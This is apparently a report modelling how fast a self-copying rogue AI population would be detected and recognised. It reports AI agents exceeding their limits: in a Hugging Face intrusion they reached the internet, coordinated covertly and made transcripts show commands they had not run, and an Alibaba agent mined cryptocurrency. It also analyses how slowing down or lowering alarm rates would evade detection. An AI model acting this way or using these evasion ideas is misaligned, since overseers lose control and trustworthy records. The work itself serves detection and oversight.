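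The table uses h = 0.001 as a central assumption and varies it tenfold in each direction. Each population starts from one instance.

| Doubling time | h = 0.01 | h = 0.001 | h = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,150 instances after 10 hours | 11,500 after 13.5 hours | 115,000 after 17 hours |
| 1 day | 49 after 5.6 days | 480 after 9 days | 4,800 after 12 days |
| 1 week | 8 after 3 weeks | 70 after 6 weeks | 690 after 9 weeks |
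| 30 days | 3 after 6 weeks | 17 after 4 months | 160 after 7 months |

Faster growth brings the first alarm sooner, but the population is larger by then. With h at 0.001, the median first alarm comes after 693 instance-days, whatever the growth rate. A population that doubles every hour reaches that total in half a day and accumulates most of it in the last few hours, when it has thousands of instances. One that doubles every month takes four months and has no more than 17 instances by then.

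If h is ten times lower, the alarm comes about 3.3 doublings later. The delay is only about three hours if the population doubles every hour, but more than three months if it doubles every 30 days. A good estimate of h is therefore most useful for predicting the date of the alarm when growth is slow and the size of the population when growth is fast.

A population that doubles every hour could also run short of machines before the median alarm. If only 5,000 machines were usable, as in the saturation example, that alarm would come after 15.5 hours instead of 13.5, when there were about 4,500 instances.

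### The spread around the median

The first alarm could easily come well before or after the median. With daily doubling and h at 0.001, nine out of ten first alarms come between day 5 and day 11, when the population has between 37 and 2,080 instances. With monthly doubling, they come between about five weeks and six months, when the population has between 2 and 70.

*The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues, 2021) studies how chance affects the size of an infection cluster when someone first detects it. In the birth-death model, losses barely change the range of population sizes at the first alarm, provided T is net of losses. But losses also mean that many populations never cause an alarm. If the copying rate is twice the loss rate and the population doubles daily, only about one in 700 of the lines that die out causes an alarm first.

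### Delays in detection

The basic formula assumes that an instance can cause an alarm as soon as it starts running. If no one can detect an instance until λ after it starts, Mastin and colleagues' formula multiplies the population size at the first alarm by 2^(λ/T).

Mastin and colleagues applied their method to a disease of rhododendrons in Britain. Inspectors could see symptoms after about 14 days, while a quick test could find the infection after three. But the test cost more per plant and missed more infections, and finding the disease 11 days earlier helped little because infections took about 210 days to double. Achieving the same level of protection cost 1.9 times as much with the test as with visual inspection. The test would have been the better choice only if infections had doubled in less than about 12 days.

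A company that waits for a bill instead of using immediate usage alerts also delays its first alarm. If the bill arrives 15 days after the use, the delay makes a population that doubles every 30 days 1.4 times as large at the first alarm. If the population doubles every day and has enough machines, the same delay makes it 33,000 times as large. Bills can therefore be a useful alarm for slow growth, but they come far too late for a population that doubles every day or every hour.

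### Alarms caused by copying

An instance might be most noticeable while it is breaking into a machine or sending a large file to it. The chance of an alarm would then depend partly on the number of copies made, as well as on how long they had been running. If each new instance has a chance a of causing an alarm as it is set up, and there are no losses, the median becomes

N − N0 = ln 2 / (a + hT/ln 2)

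With a and h both at 0.001, a population that doubles every hour causes its first alarm at about 650 instances, after nine hours, instead of at the 11,500 it would reach if only running instances caused alarms. If it doubles every month, the first alarm still comes at about 17 instances. A fast-growing population makes many copies in very little time, so copying is much more likely than running to cause its first alarm.

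Failed attempts at copying could also set off an alarm. In Palisade's trials, Qwen3.5-122B made one working copy in about five attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an alarm, a population with that success rate would produce a median of about 130 new instances before the first alarm, even if running instances never cause one.

A case of illicit cryptocurrency mining gives some support for looking at break-ins as well as computing use. The security company Darktrace investigated the mining, which took place on a cloud server that gave its owner access to AI models. Darktrace recorded many unusual connection attempts from outside before the mining started, but it could not confirm that any had succeeded, so the attacker may have got in another way.

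### Evidence on h from stolen AI access

The value h = 0.001 is an assumption, and nobody has published a measurement of h for rogue AI agents. We cannot estimate it from Palisade's replication experiments, because the targets had no defences. The closest evidence comes from criminals who steal access to AI models and leave the account holder to pay.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes several such thefts investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million before the abuse ended.

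Those charges give a rough idea of h. At Anthropic's estimated prices, agents using the capacity of one reference instance would generate about $290 to $590 in charges a day, so $1 million in charges represents 1,700 to 3,400 instance-days. One alarm over that many instance-days would put h at about 0.0003 to 0.0006, within the range in the table. If h were 0.001, the median first alarm would come after $200,000 to $400,000 in charges.

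This calculation is very rough. The $1 million figure comes from the worst cases, and the first alert may have gone off well before anyone stopped the abuse, so the true h could be much higher. But it could be lower, because the figures leave out undiscovered thefts. The criminals may also have used models with different prices.

Some thefts set off alarms much faster. In another case in the same report, a network of hijacked machines made millions of requests to AI models before someone revoked the stolen credentials after about 24 hours. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a May 2026 theft, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before automatic limits slowed the traffic. Shivam does not report when the victim found out or how much it had to pay.

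According to Shivam, a single request with stolen access can look normal, but a sudden increase in use, an unfamiliar region or an unusual choice of model can give the theft away. The CrowdStrike thief was easy to spot because so much use came from one account in two minutes. A rogue instance using the same account steadily would add much less per minute, so the time it took to notice the thief is probably a poor guide to h for a small population.

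Google's analysts say that current AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, according to Help Net Security. The analysts expect later tools to be stealthier. If they are right, a value of h based on 2026 attacks would be too high for later agents, unless monitoring improved at the same rate.

### The Alibaba training agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a research team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an AI agent called ROME that set off a security alarm during training, though no one had told it to break the rules. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and network traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

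The researchers first suspected a wrongly configured network or an outside attacker. The violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic occurred when the agent was running code and using software tools. The agent had used some of the team's GPUs for mining and had opened a connection from one of the cloud servers to an outside address, neither of which was part of its assigned tasks.

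*Let It Flow* describes an agent that was still running on its developer's servers, and does not report that it copied itself, so this was not a rogue population. Axios nevertheless presented the case as an escape in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

The mining took computing power away from training, but the researchers write that the first alarm came from the firewall rather than from their training measurements. An estimate based only on excess computing use would therefore have put the alarm later than it came. The case also suggests that h could be fairly high on a well-monitored company network, although one discovered incident cannot show how many others went unnoticed.

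### Decoys

A decoy system, or honeypot, imitates a real service but has no legitimate users. Any contact with it is therefore suspicious, and an intruder has no normal activity to hide among.

In the summer of 2026, a decoy that the security company Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service caught an attack agent looking for AI models to use at other people's expense. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the agent's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out. The instructions told the model to look for new targets, steal credentials and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

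Symantec's decoy never ran the attacker's tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, so the researchers saw what the agent was supposed to do but not whether it worked. Their evidence therefore does not establish the claim in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* that the agent recruited new AI systems by itself. TechRadar notes that Symantec did not give a number of victims. People built and launched this agent, so it is evidence about what a decoy can catch, not about rogue agents acting alone.

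The chance that a rogue instance contacts a decoy depends on how many systems it tries and what share of them are decoys. If it tries 100 systems a day and one in 100,000 is a decoy, it will contact one about every 1,000 days. Decoys alone would give an h of 0.001 if every contact produced an alert.

In practice, decoys receive far too many contacts for that, and someone still has to find the few important ones among thousands of others. Symantec's recorded more than 127,000 requests, most of them from people or programs looking for exposed AI services or trying stolen credentials. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found three operators using its decoys to run attack tools between March and May 2026. Its *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts in all across its decoy network.

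Smaller sets of records are easier to examine but can take a long time to collect. From May 2025 to July 2026, TrendAI ran decoys that imitated a tool for building AI applications. The decoys recorded 1,180 attempts to exploit one weakness and led the researchers to a previously undocumented mining operation.

A decoy can also reveal an operation that has made almost no money. Security Buzz's *How a Single AI Prompt Built a 90-Host Botnet* describes one that had taken over 91 machines and earned about £5. Darktrace found it when one of its decoys captured the attack software, which an AI model had written. Estimating h requires not only the number of machines but also how long they had been running and how many earlier alarms there had been.

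### Polls of the public

Surveys can pick up incidents that people never report to a security company. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is some evidence against a very large rise in attacks on the public over those months.

A steady share of people reporting incidents from one poll to the next is weak evidence against a rogue population. If each poll had 2,000 respondents and 10 per cent of them reported an incident, the share would have to change by nearly two percentage points, or about five million adults, before the difference was statistically clear. A population that had broken into a few thousand servers would not visibly affect the result, even if every owner had noticed.

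## How long it takes to recognise what an alarm means

If a rogue population doubles every T days and people take L days after the first alarm to recognise what it means, the population grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during the delay. A ten-day delay multiplies the population by 1,024 if it doubles daily, but by only 1.26 if it doubles every 30 days.

By the same formula, investigators have about 3.3 doubling times to recognise what an alarm means if the population is to grow less than tenfold in the meantime. That is about 3.3 hours if the population doubles every hour, 3.3 days if it doubles every day and 100 days if it doubles every month.

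A shortage of machines would limit the growth. With daily doubling and the central assumption for alarms (h = 0.001), the median population at the first alarm is about 480 instances. Ten more days of unchecked growth would take it to about 490,000, or 2.5 per cent of world capacity. If only 5,000 machines were usable, the population would fill 90 per cent of them within six and a half days of the alarm, and a longer delay in recognising what the alarm meant would add few instances.

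Using the average delay is misleading when growth is fast. Suppose recognition is equally likely to take five days or 15. A population that doubles daily would grow 32-fold in five days and 32,768-fold in 15. The average of those two results is about 16 times the 1,024-fold growth expected from a ten-day delay. If the population doubles monthly, averaging the results gives almost the same answer as using the average delay. Estimates for fast growth should therefore show the results for a short delay and a long one separately.

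### When one alarm is not enough

A single weak alarm may not justify an investigation. Rob T. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. On the website of SANS, a security training organisation, he writes that the early probing produced low-confidence signals, each too weak to escalate.

Suppose people recognise the population only after m alarms. If each instance has the same daily chance h of causing one, the median number of instance-days before the m-th alarm is about (m − 1/3)/h, compared with 0.693/h for the first. Once the population is much larger than it was at onset, its size is proportional to the total instance-days so far. The median population is therefore about 14 times as large at the tenth alarm as at the first, so the tenth alarm comes 3.8 doublings after the first. The hundredth comes 7.2 doublings after the first.

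Waiting for ten alarms instead of one takes less than four extra days if the population doubles daily, and almost four months if it doubles every 30 days. Most of the delay may therefore come from waiting for enough evidence when growth is slow, while the time people need to investigate the alarms matters more when growth is fast.

This assumes that the same people see every alarm. If alarms fall at random on 1,000 organisations that do not share reports, it takes about 38 alarms before at least one organisation is likely to have had two. An investigator with access to all the reports would have two after the second alarm, about 4.5 doublings sooner.

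### How long ordinary intruders stay undetected

Dwell time is how long an attacker is inside a system before anyone detects the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The often-quoted figure of 10 days comes from Mandiant's 2024 report and is out of date.

Dwell time is not the same as L. It starts when the attacker gets in, so adding 14 days to the date of the first alarm would count some of the time twice. It ends when somebody detects one intrusion, and that person may not know that an AI agent is responsible or that other organisations have the same problem. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found.

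The median also combines very different attackers. Some criminals want an immediate effect and destroy their victims' backups, which is hard to overlook. For espionage, and for North Korean workers who get jobs at foreign companies, the median was 122 days. The espionage software BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some cases. A rogue population that wanted to keep its machines would resemble a spy more than someone demanding a ransom.

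But the longest-lasting intruders often hide on devices that could not run a rogue instance. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median partly to attackers on edge devices, such as routers, which typically lack standard monitoring. Kutscher notes that these devices have very little storage. An agent might get into a network through a router, but the router could not store a 119-gigabyte model or house the chips to run it.

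Dwell times also provide a rough check on h. If half of all intrusions are discovered within 122 days and the daily chance of discovery is constant, that chance is 0.693/122, or 0.0057, nearly six times the central assumption. With a three-day doubling time, the median first discovery would then come after about 15 days, when there were 29 instances. With the 14-day median dwell time, it would come after six days, when there were four. A population could therefore be exposed early even if a typical instance could hide for months, because only one has to be found. However, an ordinary intrusion may involve many machines, so the chance per instance could be lower.

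Slow growth also makes it harder for investigators to trace how a population started. Kutscher warns that companies that keep logs for the standard 90 days can't see how an intruder got in 400 days earlier. A population that doubles every 30 days doubles only three times in 90 days. If it had reached 1,000 instances, the surviving logs would begin when it already had about 125, and the records of its origin would have been gone for months.

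### What three computer worms show

Computer worms are the best measured examples of software that spreads exponentially. Three papers give figures for the best-known outbreaks: *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002), *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017).

| Worm | Early doubling time | Machines infected | What made it visible | How soon people understood it |
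|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 37 minutes | 359,000 in a day | Connection attempts to random addresses | Analysts had already studied a slower version |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Congested networks, failed cash machines, cancelled flights | Many sites were blocking it within about an hour |
| Mirai, August 2016 | 75 minutes | 600,000 at its peak | Attempts to log in to household devices, then huge floods of traffic | The first public analysis came after about a month |

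Code Red fits the logistic curve well. With one machine infected at the start, a limit of 359,000 machines and a doubling time of 37 minutes, the formula gives 13.3 hours to reach 90 per cent of the limit. Moore, Shannon and Brown found that the worm infected 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. The doubling time comes from the same outbreak, so this comparison tests the shape of the curve, not whether anyone could have predicted the worm's speed.

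Slammer spread too fast for people to stop it. At its early rate, it would have reached 75,000 machines in 16 doublings, or little more than two minutes. Congestion from its own traffic slowed it, but it still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Network operators who worked out how to block it within an hour were quick by normal standards, but the growth had already ended.

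Mirai shows that assuming a constant doubling time can lead to large errors. It infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, consistent with doubling every 75 minutes. At that rate it would have reached 600,000 four hours later, but it took until late November. Over those months its doubling time averaged about 37 days, some 700 times as long as at the start.

Mirai also went unrecognised for a long time, given how active it was. It began spreading on 1 August 2016, but the first public analysis appeared only at the end of that month. Many people outside computer security first heard of it in September and October, when its operators used it to take well-known websites offline.

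### Why AI agents could be harder to spot than worms

All three worms found victims by trying huge numbers of addresses, most of which were useless. Researchers could watch this with a network telescope, a block of internet addresses with no real computers on it. Moore and colleagues used one covering about one in every 256 addresses. An infected machine that tried ten random addresses a second would contact it about every 26 seconds. At the peak, Slammer's victims together made more than 55 million attempts a second.

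An agent can choose its targets more carefully by reading public documentation, looking for leaked passwords or asking a search service which machines run a particular program. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset. They could use those without trying random addresses, so a network telescope would have detected nothing.

Worms were also easy to recognise once someone had captured a copy, because every copy behaved almost identically. Mirai put the target's address in a part of each probe that normally holds a random number, so Antonakakis and colleagues could pick out its traffic in older recordings. AI agents can write a different attack for each machine, so a sign that reliably identifies one instance might not identify the next.

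Agents are conspicuous in other ways, though. A rogue instance has to move a model of perhaps 100 gigabytes and then keep expensive chips busy, while Slammer fitted into a single packet of a few hundred bytes. The Hugging Face agents also took about 17,600 actions in less than five days, according to the company's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The worms are therefore good evidence about how exponential spread behaves, but weak evidence that people would recognise a rogue AI population within hours.

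### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents in this case were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do. The company's technical report on the incident describes several warnings in the weeks before the attack.

In May agents started leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that OpenAI let them use to install tools. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team saw examples of both around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about port scanning, in which a program checks which services a computer offers. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop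 the run.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. After an alert the next day, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

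The attack on Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents went from running code on one part of a server to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's timeline, as Schneier quotes it, starts on 9 July because it includes preparations on a machine outside both companies.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, although the company did not know which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

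At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Responders started shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, still unaware of any connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI realised during this exchange that the two incidents were one. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

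The delay depends on which event it is measured from. Recognition came one day after the 19 July alert, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, nine days after the break-in began, 23 days after the June alert and 55 days after 26 May. The earlier warnings could have revealed that agents were cooperating without permission and getting onto the internet, though not the attack itself, which had yet to happen. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

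Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models responsible. They then found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after recognition, on systems that the company controlled.

### Agents that OpenAI had started itself

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

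OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its experiments, and some of them discovered the board. More arrived when the company started new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell after many of the runs ended on 12 July. The rise in the number of agents on the board over several days could look like a population copying itself, but a self-sustaining population would not have depended on OpenAI to start new agents or stopped when the tests finished.

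At 30 agents per instance, the 1,200 agents would occupy 40 reference instances, or 80 chips. They caused a serious security incident while using far too little computing power to affect any published total. The case is useful evidence about how people interpret alarms, but it provides no doubling time.

### What an outside investigator would lack

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the messages from the board. Even so, they needed six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, partly because the first sets of data were incomplete. They had so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their report came out on 26 August.

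The developer's records were not entirely trustworthy either. Some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The researchers found small examples of this in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

An investigator outside the company would normally have no transcripts. Hugging Face was unusually lucky because, while stopping the intrusion, its team recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The team then used an AI model to decode most of the hidden commands. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of days, although commercial models had refused the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself.

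The agents also left misleading evidence. According to SANS, the affected systems contained code from the test that was indistinguishable from real attack software, and Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure as a precaution. An investigator could easily waste days on such traces, or mistake one population's activity for several unrelated attacks.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing credentials and an outside account. The same method could link break-ins by rogue instances if they shared passwords or storage. It would be less useful if each instance had its own accounts, and there might be no developer who could confirm the answer from its records. But Hugging Face recognised an AI attacker within five days of the break-in without OpenAI's help, so developer logs are not essential for recognising that an attacker is an AI.

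### Medicare and Anthropic

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026, while researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the most detailed account of what followed, based on government documents released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

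That was another 29 days, or 84 in total. OpenAI attributes the time between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The email went to a public inbox for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it received hoaxes. They saw the message after almost 36 hours, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking whether the flaw was real on the Monday. According to Information Age, the news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days after the email.

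The published accounts of this case describe no alarm from the portal, so the problem was not a slow response to one. The agency seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI. If the agent had been running outside any developer's control, nobody would have had those billions of runs to search, and the breach might have stayed unknown until something else drew attention to it.

Anthropic's incidents also came to light months after they began. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. The disclosure therefore came 91 to 120 days after the earliest breach. Anthropic must have recognised the problem before announcing it, so this is an upper limit on how long recognition took.

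None of these incidents involved a self-replicating population. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents were all running in their developers' own tests, and the developers could go back through their records once they knew what to look for.

### Choosing a delay for an estimate

The delays in these cases would have very different effects on a population that was growing:

| Measured delay | Days | Growth if T is 3 days | Growth if T is 30 days |
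|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 19 July alert to the link with Hugging Face | 1 | 1.3 times | 1.02 times |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to the link | 4 | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Mandiant's median dwell time | 14 | 25 times | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's 27 June alert to the link | 23 | 200 times | 1.7 times |
| OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach to its email | 29 | 810 times | 2.0 times |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 84 | More than the world's AI chips could hold | 7 times |
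| Mandiant's median for espionage | 122 | More than the world's AI chips could hold | 17 times |

Only some of these figures measure the delay between an alarm and its recognition. The two Mandiant figures and the 84 days for Medicare start at the intrusion, so in an estimate they should replace the time to the first alarm, not be added to it.

The four-day delay is a reasonable short case for L because Hugging Face had already announced an AI attack, OpenAI had the agents' records, and the two companies could compare credentials. A delay of three to four weeks is plausible if responders dismiss an early alert, as they did in June, or if organisations are slow to pass on a warning. Ten days is a sensible working value between these, though no one has measured the delay for a real rogue population.

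The delay would probably get shorter as the population grew, because more instances would cause more alarms. A fast-growing population might cause hundreds within a few days of the first, and people would then have much stronger evidence that the alarms were connected than OpenAI's responders had on 27 June. But there would also be far more machines to investigate, so a team that could understand one break-in within a day might still take weeks to find out how large the population was.

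## Complete estimates for hourly, daily, weekly and monthly doubling

A complete estimate combines the doubling time with four other inputs: a starting population of one instance, a 0.001 chance per day that each instance causes an alarm, a visibility threshold of 1 per cent of world capacity, and a delay of nine days from first alarm to recognition. The delay is based on the time between the start of the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible. With a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents, the threshold is 200,000 reference instances, which a population starting from one instance reaches after 17.6 doublings.

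With weekly doubling, the median first alarm comes on day 43, when there are about 70 instances. Nine days later, on day 52, the population has grown by a factor of 2.4 (2^(9/7)) to about 170. It reaches 200,000 on day 123.

| Doubling time | Median first alarm | Instances at the alarm | Recognition | Instances at recognition | 1% of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13.5 hours | 11,500 | Day 10 | As many as the available machines allow | 17.6 hours |
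| 1 day | Day 9 | 480 | Day 17.9 | 246,000 | Day 17.6 |
| 1 week | Day 43 | 70 | Day 52 | 170 | Day 123 |
| 30 days | Day 123 | 17 | Day 132 | 21 | Day 528 |

These dates assume that the first instance's line survives, that the doubling time already accounts for losses, and that world capacity stays constant. If capacity keeps growing at the recent rate, the last two dates move to day 127 and day 594.

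After about 24 hours, a population that doubles hourly would need every AI chip in the world, so its growth would have to stop more than eight days before recognition. A population that doubles monthly would still be tiny when people recognised it, and would need another 13 months to reach 1 per cent of capacity.

With Epoch AI's older January total (16.2 doublings), the population would reach the threshold after 16 hours, 16 days, 113 days or 486 days for hourly, daily, weekly and monthly doubling, respectively. With daily doubling, it would pass the threshold almost two days before recognition, instead of about seven hours before with the updated total.

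People recognise the population before it reaches 1 per cent of world capacity if its doubling time is longer than about 25 hours, and afterwards if it is shorter. That threshold falls to about four hours if recognition comes one day after the alarm, and rises to 2.8 days if it comes 29 days after.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, with weekly doubling as the starting case, gives these results:

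| Input | Range | Recognition | Instances at recognition | 1% of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 1 to 30 days | Day 18 to 132 | 246,000 to 21 | Day 18 to 528 |
| Alarm chance per instance per day | 0.01 to 0.0001 | Day 30 to 75 | 19 to 1,700 | No change |
| Delay from alarm to recognition | 1 to 29 days | Day 44 to 72 | 77 to 1,230 | No change |
| Instances at onset | 10 to 1 | Day 30 to 52 | 190 to 170 | Day 100 to 123 |
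| Share of capacity that people notice (instead of 1%) | 0.1% to 10% | No change | No change | Day 100 to 147 |
| Hardware per instance | Eight H100s to one A100 | No change | No change | Day 109 to 142 |
| World capacity, in H100-equivalents | 22 to 57 million | No change | No change | Day 117 to 127 |

The doubling time has by far the largest effect on both dates. The recognition date depends next on the alarm chance, then on the delay and the number of founders. The date when the population becomes visible in capacity figures depends next on the share that people notice, followed in order by the hardware per instance, the number of founders and the world total.

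Whether the chance of an alarm or the delay in understanding it matters more depends on the speed of growth. With daily doubling, the same range of alarm chances shifts recognition by about a week, while the range of delays shifts it by four weeks. With monthly doubling, the alarm chance shifts recognition by six months, and the delay still shifts it by four weeks. Shortening the time people need to understand an alarm is therefore the better priority if growth is fast, and making each instance more likely to cause an alarm is the better priority if growth is slow.

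Chance adds to the uncertainty even if every input is right. With weekly doubling, nine out of ten first alarms come between day 18 and day 58. If the copying rate is twice the loss rate, nine out of ten surviving populations reach 1 per cent of capacity between day 105 and day 146.

Agents might also change two inputs at once by slowing down. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI safety, suggests that a worm could work at off-peak hours and limit its use of each machine. The owner would then have more time to react but be less likely to notice anything.

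Slowing down lets the population grow larger before the first alarm only if it reduces the product of the alarm chance and the doubling time. If it halves the alarm chance and doubles the doubling time from one week to two, the first alarm still comes at 70 instances, but on day 86 instead of day 43. If it cuts the alarm chance to a tenth with the same two-week doubling time, the population grows to about 340 before the first alarm, on day 118.

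### Starting with 700 instances, or with only 5,000 machines

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a group of 700 instances escaped and doubled weekly, the first alarm would come on the first day, and people would recognise the population on day 10, when it had about 1,900 instances. It would reach 1 per cent of world capacity on day 57, compared with day 123 for a population with one founder. People would recognise it six weeks sooner than the one-founder population, but would then have to deal with eleven times as many instances.

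At 30 agents per instance, however, 700 agents would occupy only about 23 instances. That moves the median alarm to day 14 and recognition to day 23, when the population would occupy about 220 instances. It would reach 1 per cent of capacity on day 91. Counting each agent as a whole instance would make that date almost five weeks too early.

A shortage of machines has little effect on the daily row until after the alarm. With 5,000 usable machines and logistic growth, the median alarm still comes on day 9, at about 460 instances. By recognition on day 18, there are 4,900 instances instead of 246,000. They fill 98 per cent of the pool but are far below the visibility threshold.

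### Dating the onset from a count

Investigators who have found a population can use the doubling formula to estimate when it started. Suppose they count 2,000 instances and find that the number doubles every 1.5 days. Growing from one instance to 2,000 takes just under 11 doublings, so the population started about 16 days before the count.

Chance in the first few copies makes this uncertain by about three days either way, if the copying rate is twice the loss rate. That is one standard deviation (1.85 doubling times), and the range that covers nine cases out of ten is 13 to 21 days. Errors in the assumptions can move the date further:

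| What the estimate got wrong | Corrected onset |
|---|---|
| Investigators found only a quarter of the instances | 19 days ago |
| The population started with ten instances | 11 days ago |
| Instances were copied only 10% faster than they were lost, so the surviving line had an unusually fast start | 13 days ago |
| The population already fills half of a pool of 4,000 machines, so it doubled twice as fast at the start | 9 days ago |
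| The real population grew by only 41% in 1.5 days, and better searching accounts for the rest of the rise | 33 days ago |

The last two errors are the largest because they affect the doubling time. Investigators usually measure growth late, after they have started looking, when available machines may be running short and the search is improving. These errors work in opposite directions, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel.

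A doubling time measured late in an outbreak can give a badly wrong start date. The Mirai worm outbreak started less than four months before its peak, but multiplying its later average doubling time of about 37 days by its 19.2 doublings would put the start almost two years before the peak.

A better estimate would use the earliest reliable counts, based for example on when each instance first appears in server logs. Investigators should still give separate start dates for one founder and for many, because an early start with one instance and a later start with a hundred can produce the same count.

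### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives population figures that the same arithmetic can test. The scenario branches off from AI 2027 in mid-2026, when somebody releases a sufficiently capable open model. Some users deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies, often with starting funds in cryptocurrency. The population reaches about 100,000 instances by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

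Growing from one instance to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, so growth on that scale between 1 July and 1 November implies a doubling time of 7.4 days. But Ånestrand describes many separate releases, so assuming one founder is probably wrong. With 100 founders, the doubling time would be about 12 days, and with 1,000, about 18 days.

None of these rates is extreme. The worm built by Guan and colleagues took an average of 38 hours to double the number of machines it controlled, in a test network where every machine was vulnerable. A population that had to search the internet for suitable machines could easily take a week to double.

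Most of Ånestrand's rogue AIs make money, though, and growing that fast on earnings would be difficult. If starting an instance costs 30 days' rent, each instance would have to earn about 3.8 times its rent for the population to double every 7.4 days, or roughly $590 a day for a reference instance. Nobody has shown that a rogue agent could earn this much, but founders with money from their users would need to earn less at first.

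In the scenario, 70 per cent of the population of 100,000 is pursuing income in November. If each of those 70,000 agents rented the hardware of a reference instance, together they would pay about $4 billion a year, or 5 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together pay cloud providers. The full 100,000 would use 0.5 per cent of world computing capacity, so they would be hard to pick out from capacity figures, but companies might well notice that much money coming from unfamiliar customers.

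Alarms provide a stronger test. If the population starts with one founder on 1 July and doubles every 7.4 days, the median first alarm comes in mid-August and recognition nine days later. By 1 November the population would have run for about 1.07 million instance-days and caused about 1,070 alarms. For an even chance of no alarms by then, each instance's daily chance of causing one would have to be about one in 1.5 million.

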